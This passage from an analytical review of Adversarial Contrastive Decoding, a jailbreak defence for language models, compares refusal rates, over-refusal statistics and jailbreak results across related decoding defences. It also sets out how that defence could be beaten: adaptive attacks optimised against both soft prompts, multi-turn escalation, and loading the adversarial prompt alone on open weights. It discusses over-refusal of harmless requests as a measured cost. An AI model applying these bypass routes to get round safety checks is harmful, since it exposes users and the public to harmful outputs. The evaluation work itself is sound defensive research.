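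*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows that ordinary tests can miss much of the increase in refusals that a defence causes. It tested diffusion language models, which fill in a response over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Two of the defences were Self-Reminder and RPO, which adds a defensive text found by optimization. With either one, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks on average. On XSTest, however, the refusal rate was 12% without a defence, and Self-Reminder raised it by 8 percentage points and RPO by 16. ACD's published evidence on harmless requests comes from ordinary tests of the first kind, not from tests like XSTest.

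*Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (2024) found that many jailbreak defences significantly increase false refusals. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that over-refusal was consistently worse on XSTest than on 1,000 real, safe user queries. It also found that Self-Reminder's effect varied greatly between models. An over-refusal test of ACD on one model would therefore be a poor guide to its effect on another.

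There is a specific reason to expect the problem in ACD. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and the SP gives "To", which would begin an answer, a probability of 0.80 and "I", which would begin a refusal, 0.10. These numbers are again invented. With the SP alone, greedy decoding answers the question. If the AP treats the request as a harmful one, it might give "To" 0.95 and "I" only 0.005. At α = 0.5, the scores are

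"To": 0.80 / √0.95 = 0.82

"I": 0.10 / √0.005 = 1.41

and the model refuses. If L_r has taught the AP to treat the request as harmless, it might instead give "To" 0.90 and "I" 0.08. The scores are then 0.84 and 0.35, and the model answers. The result depends on whether both prompts recognize the request as harmless, and 100 safe instructions may not be enough to teach them that. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to a similar difficulty in ordinary safety training, where truly toxic prompts and prompts that merely seem toxic have ambiguous effects on what the model learns.

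In a borderline example from the preprint, the uncensored Llama 3 with ACD is asked how to use fear to manipulate voters and replies that it cannot provide information on "how fear could potentially manipulate voters". Refusing to help with manipulation is reasonable, but the reply also refuses to discuss a subject that political scientists study and journalists write about. The reply counts as a success in the harmless rate.

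### How related decoding methods handle them

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested another form of contrastive decoding, AdaCD, on these collections. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, they argue that a method which pushes the model the same way on every request, toward refusal or away from it, cannot both reduce over-refusal and keep the model safe. AdaCD instead chooses the direction at each of the first few tokens. It runs the model with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and again with no system prompt, and treats the difference between the two outputs as a measure of which tokens belong to a refusal. It then adds this difference to the model's probabilities to make refusal more likely, or subtracts it to make refusal less likely.

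AdaCD adds the difference, which makes a refusal more likely, only if both runs rank the same token first and the run without the system prompt is nearly as confident as the run with it. Otherwise it subtracts the difference. The idea is that a safety-trained model refuses a truly harmful request whether or not it is told to, so the two runs give similar outputs, while their outputs tend to differ on a harmless request that only looks harmful. AdaCD also keeps a plausibility constraint, with a threshold of 0.01 instead of Li and colleagues' 0.1.

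Qi and colleagues tested 8- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 on three sets of malicious requests, and on XSTest, OR-Bench and OKTest, which contain harmless requests that look harmful. They did not test ACD. The table shows refusal rates averaged over the three models. The last two rows show versions of their method that always add or always subtract, instead of switching between the two.

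| Method | Harmless lookalikes refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Self-CD | 21.7% | 93.1% |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.6% |
| Always add | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtract | 14.8% | 97.5% |

Self-CD, an earlier method, reverses ACD's approach. It compares the model's outputs with and without a safety-minded system prompt and subtracts the shift towards refusal that the prompt causes. The model then refuses fewer harmless requests that look harmful, but the share of malicious requests it fails to refuse rises from 0.5% to 6.9%. In this test, Self-CD also lowered GPT-4's average rating of ordinary answers from 4.43 to 3.88, with the largest losses in helpfulness and depth, and roughly doubled the time per token. AdaCD scored 4.49 and added 2% to 5% to the time, since it intervenes only at the start of a response.

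The "always add" row is the closest to ACD. ACD's formula can be rewritten as

logit_S − α × logit_A = (1 − α) × logit_S + α × (logit_S − logit_A)

The last term is the difference between a run that favours refusal and one that favours compliance, and ACD adds it for every request. In Qi and colleagues' test, a fixed addition of this kind raised refusals of harmless requests that resemble malicious ones from 29.5% to 48.0%, while refusals of malicious requests rose by less than half a percentage point. These figures can't be used as an estimate for ACD, because the contrast in that test comes from a prompt demanding that the model refuse everything and has a weight of 4.5. ACD trains both of its prompts to answer safe instructions, so its difference should be smaller on harmless requests, though how much smaller is unknown.

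AdaCD, however, relies on the model refusing harmful requests without being told to. An uncensored model would tend to answer them without a system prompt and refuse when told to, so the two runs would disagree and AdaCD would subtract the refusal. AdaCD therefore suits models with strong safety training and would not simply replace ACD, which helps most on models that lack it.

How much ACD helps depends on the model. With the handwritten safe prompt, Llama-3-8b-Instruct gave one harmful response to 300 direct requests in Zhang and colleagues' test, so a developer using it would have almost nothing to gain from ACD on such requests. In Qi and colleagues' test, the same model with no defence refused 5% of XSTest's safe prompts and 67% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that look harmful. Any further increase in refusals would worsen its existing problem of refusing harmless requests.

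## How well does it hold up against jailbreaks?

ACD stopped most jailbreak attempts in its developers' 2024 test, but that test covered only one model and two fixed, handwritten jailbreak prompts. In later studies, related methods blocked nearly every attack for some combinations of model and jailbreak and almost none for others, so the 2024 result is weak evidence of how ACD would perform with other models or jailbreaks.

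### Two handwritten jailbreaks

ACD's developers inserted AdvBench requests into two existing jailbreak templates. AIM instructs the model to role-play an amoral character who never refuses, while refusal suppression forbids apologies, disclaimers and many words that refusals normally contain. They tested Mistral-7b-Instruct and compared ACD with ordinary decoding using the handwritten safe prompt. The first row of the table repeats the main experiment's results on direct AdvBench requests.

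| Requests | HLR, safe prompt | HLR, ACD | ASR, safe prompt | ASR, ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.83 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Role-play | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Refusal suppression | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The attack success rate (ASR) counts only requests that the model answered safely before the jailbreak:

ASR = requests answered safely before and harmfully after / requests answered safely before

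The model answers more direct requests safely with ACD than with the safe prompt, so ACD's ASR has a larger denominator. If the test used the same 100 requests as the main experiment, the role-play turned about 65 of 83 safe answers into harmful ones with the safe prompt, and about 22 of 96 with ACD.

With ACD, refusal suppression had almost no effect, since the harmless rate was the same as for direct requests. The role-play jailbreak still led to harmful answers for a quarter of the requests, compared with 4% without a jailbreak. That rate is high if an attacker can rephrase a request and try again.

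Mistral's baseline figures under refusal suppression are inconsistent. A harmless rate of 0.44 means 56 harmful answers out of 100. Mistral gave only 17 harmful answers to the direct requests, so at least 39 of the 56 must be new, which would make the ASR at least 0.47 instead of the reported 0.41. Either one of the figures is wrong or the jailbreak test used different requests. The discrepancy is small compared with ACD's improvement.

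The choice of baseline matters more, because the test did not include the SP alone or any other contrastive method and so doesn't show how much the subtraction contributed. On the uncensored Llama 3, most of ACD's benefit on direct requests seemed to come from the SP, and the same could be true for jailbreaks.

### How much of a jailbreak the subtraction cancels

ACD's developers credit the AP for the improvement. They argue that the AP is itself a jailbreak, made of trained vectors instead of words, and that subtracting its effect makes harmful output less likely. Whether this helps against another jailbreak depends on how that jailbreak affects each of the two runs.

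This is easiest to see in terms of the odds of refusal, meaning the probability of a token that begins a refusal divided by the probability of one that begins a harmful answer. Dividing the ACD scores of the two tokens gives

final odds = odds under the SP / (odds under the AP)^α

and the model refuses if the final odds are above 1. In the earlier example of the threatening letter, the odds were 0.40/0.55 = 0.73 under the SP and 0.04/0.90 = 0.044 under the AP. The table shows what could happen at α = 0.5 if the user adds a jailbreak. The numbers are again invented.

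| Effect of the jailbreak | Odds under SP | Odds under AP | Final odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 0.73 | 0.044 | 3.4 | refuses |
| Both odds fall tenfold | 0.073 | 0.0044 | 1.1 | refuses |
| Only the SP odds fall tenfold | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.34 | complies |
| Both runs become identical | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.27 | complies |

The second row, where the model would have complied under the SP alone, supports the developers' explanation. When a jailbreak weakens refusal equally in both runs, the subtraction cancels part of the effect, so a tenfold fall in the odds of refusal becomes about threefold.

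In the third row, the subtraction cancels none of the jailbreak's effect. This is plausible because the AP has already removed most of the model's resistance, so the jailbreak may have little left to change in that run.

In the last row, the two runs are identical, so contrasting them leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged and the model responds as it would with the SP alone. When Zhang and colleagues removed the SP, a similar lack of contrast made ACD fail even without a jailbreak.

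ACD can produce a refusal even when refusal is unlikely under the SP, as long as it is much less likely under the AP. At α = 0.5, if the odds of refusal are 1 to 10 under the SP, they must be below 1 to 100 under the AP. If they are 1 to 100 under the SP, they must be below 1 to 10,000 under the AP. ACD therefore needs a much larger gap between the two runs to resist a stronger jailbreak. The developers did not publish token probabilities under the two jailbreaks, so we can't tell which case describes the role-play.

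The contrast may also weaken once a harmful answer has begun. Both runs continue the same response, and a few sentences of harmful text make further harmful text more likely under either prompt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who did not develop ACD, describe this tendency in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. They added the words "Note that this is" to partly written responses and measured how likely the model was to continue with "illegal and unethical". That continuation was more likely after harmful text than after harmless text. Without the added words, however, jailbroken models usually carried on with the harmful answer, sometimes adding a warning at the end.

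### Jailbreak tests of related methods

ROSE is the method most similar to ACD in these later tests, since it performs the same subtraction with handwritten prompts. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ROSE and Self-CD against seven kinds of jailbreak, including the AIM role-play. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model blocked, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | AIM: no defence | AIM: Self-CD | AIM: ROSE | All seven: no defence | All seven: Self-CD | All seven: ROSE |
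|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 94 | 100 | 38 | 55 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 69 | 99 | 41 | 38 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 4 | 7 | 30 | 32 | 51 |

Against the role-play, ROSE gained 43 points on Llama but only 1 on Gemma, so ACD's gain of 54 points on Mistral could vary just as much between models. ROSE's results also depended on the attack. Another attack, ReNeLLM, rewrites a harmful request and hides it inside a nested scenario. ROSE raised the share of ReNeLLM attacks blocked on Gemma from 27% to 87%, but on Qwen the share fell from 3% to zero.

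These gains came with a large loss of quality. In AlpacaEval comparisons with the same model undefended, where 50% would mean equal quality, ROSE's and Self-CD's answers each won only 1% to 3% of the time. Some attacks may therefore have failed because the model answered badly rather than because it refused. But the output can't have been mostly nonsense, because models using ROSE gave substantive answers to 82% to 97% of harmless requests that look harmful.

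ACD's own AlpacaEval results showed no comparable collapse. Its training on safe instructions may prevent one, or the two studies may have applied the subtraction differently. A strong defence does not have to reduce quality this much. Dang and colleagues' TERM monitors how widely the model spreads its attention as it writes and weakens or reverses part of one layer's contribution. It blocked between 89% and 98% of the attacks on average, and its answers won 49% to 52% of the AlpacaEval comparisons.

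Yinzhi Zhao and colleagues tested two other methods related to ACD. Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) trains a soft safety prompt but subtracts nothing, so it gives some idea of how an SP might perform alone. SafeDecoding contrasts the model with a safer copy. The researchers applied seven jailbreak methods to all 520 AdvBench requests and judged the responses with the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3-8B. The table shows the percentage of safe responses. Their own method, SafeProbing, turns the "illegal and unethical" test into a defence.

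| Defence | Mistral: direct | Mistral: jailbreaks | Qwen2.5: direct | Qwen2.5: jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 12.3 | 99.6 | 31.0 |
| DRO | 98.8 | 28.8 | 99.8 | 38.4 |
| SafeDecoding | 63.3 | 19.3 | 99.0 | 32.7 |
| SafeProbing | 97.3 | 98.2 | 99.8 | 95.1 |

On Mistral, DRO made almost every response to a direct request safe, yet most jailbreaks still succeeded. ACD's high harmless rates on direct requests therefore don't show how well it performs under attack. DRO's effect also varied widely between attacks. It raised the share of safe responses on Mistral from 33% to 72% against PAIR, which refines a prompt over several rounds, but the share fell from 3% to 2% against another attack, IFSJ.

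SafeProbing does much better because it doesn't rely on the model refusing at the start. It checks the unfinished response at randomly chosen points and replaces it with a fixed refusal if the words "illegal and unethical" become likely enough. It refused 18 of XSTest's safe prompts on Qwen and 11 on Mistral. A developer could run a check like this alongside ACD to catch harmful answers that ACD fails to prevent, though this would require more computation.

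SafeDecoding's weak results here contrast with the view of Zhang and colleagues, who call it excellent against jailbreaks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence for that view in *SafeInt*, where they tested six jailbreak methods on Vicuna-7b using 50 AdvBench requests. SafeDecoding cut the average share of successful attacks from 67% to 7%. Both studies tested AutoDAN, which automatically searches for readable jailbreak prompts. SafeDecoding cut its success rate from 82% to 10% on Vicuna but only from 86% to 81% on Qwen. The studies used different models, judges and attack prompts, so the gap may not be due to the model alone, but it does show that a contrastive defence's good results in one setting may not carry over to another.

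Simple prompts also work better against some attacks than others. In tests on Vicuna, Self-Reminder cut the success rate of GCG, which adds an optimized string of tokens to the request, from 90% to 4%. Against DeepInception, which relies on an invented scenario, it cut the success rate only from 64% to 46%. Two templates are too few to show how a defence handles jailbreaks in general.

### Attacks designed around the defence

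Both templates in the 2024 test were written without ACD in mind, so neither was an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. This matters especially for optimized attacks such as GCG, which uses the model's gradients to adjust the added tokens until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Tokens chosen for the undefended model may fail against ACD simply because ACD changes the scores. An attacker who knows about ACD can run both prompts and optimize against the combined scores instead.

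Such an attacker could make a compliant opening more likely in the SP run, or less likely in the AP run, whose scores ACD subtracts. If refusal scored higher than compliance in the AP run, the subtraction would push the model towards compliance. How easily an attacker could find text that does this is unknown.

The 2024 test of ACD included no adaptive attacks and no automatically optimized prompts. Dang and colleagues likewise leave adaptive attacks on TERM to future work. Wu and colleagues did test their defence, SafeInt, against adaptive attacks and report that it remained effective. SafeInt changes the model's internal representations of jailbreak prompts to resemble those of openly harmful requests, which the model already refuses. They trained it on jailbreaks from GCG alone, and it also worked against the five other methods in their main test.

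The 2024 test also didn't cover attacks that escalate over several turns. The SP and AP are at the start of the input, so their influence might weaken as the conversation grows. An attacker might also use earlier turns to make the two runs more alike before asking for anything harmful.

A company that runs a model with ACD could keep its soft prompts secret, but this would offer limited protection. The training method is public and takes only minutes, so an attacker with the same open weights could train a similar pair and develop attacks against it. It is also unknown whether those attacks would work against the company's own prompts.

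ACD offers no protection once someone runs the weights on their own computer. It doesn't change the weights, so that person can decode normally without either soft prompt. They could also load the AP alone, which would make the model more likely to answer harmful requests. ACD can therefore protect a service whose operator controls the decoding, but it can't make releasing open weights safer.
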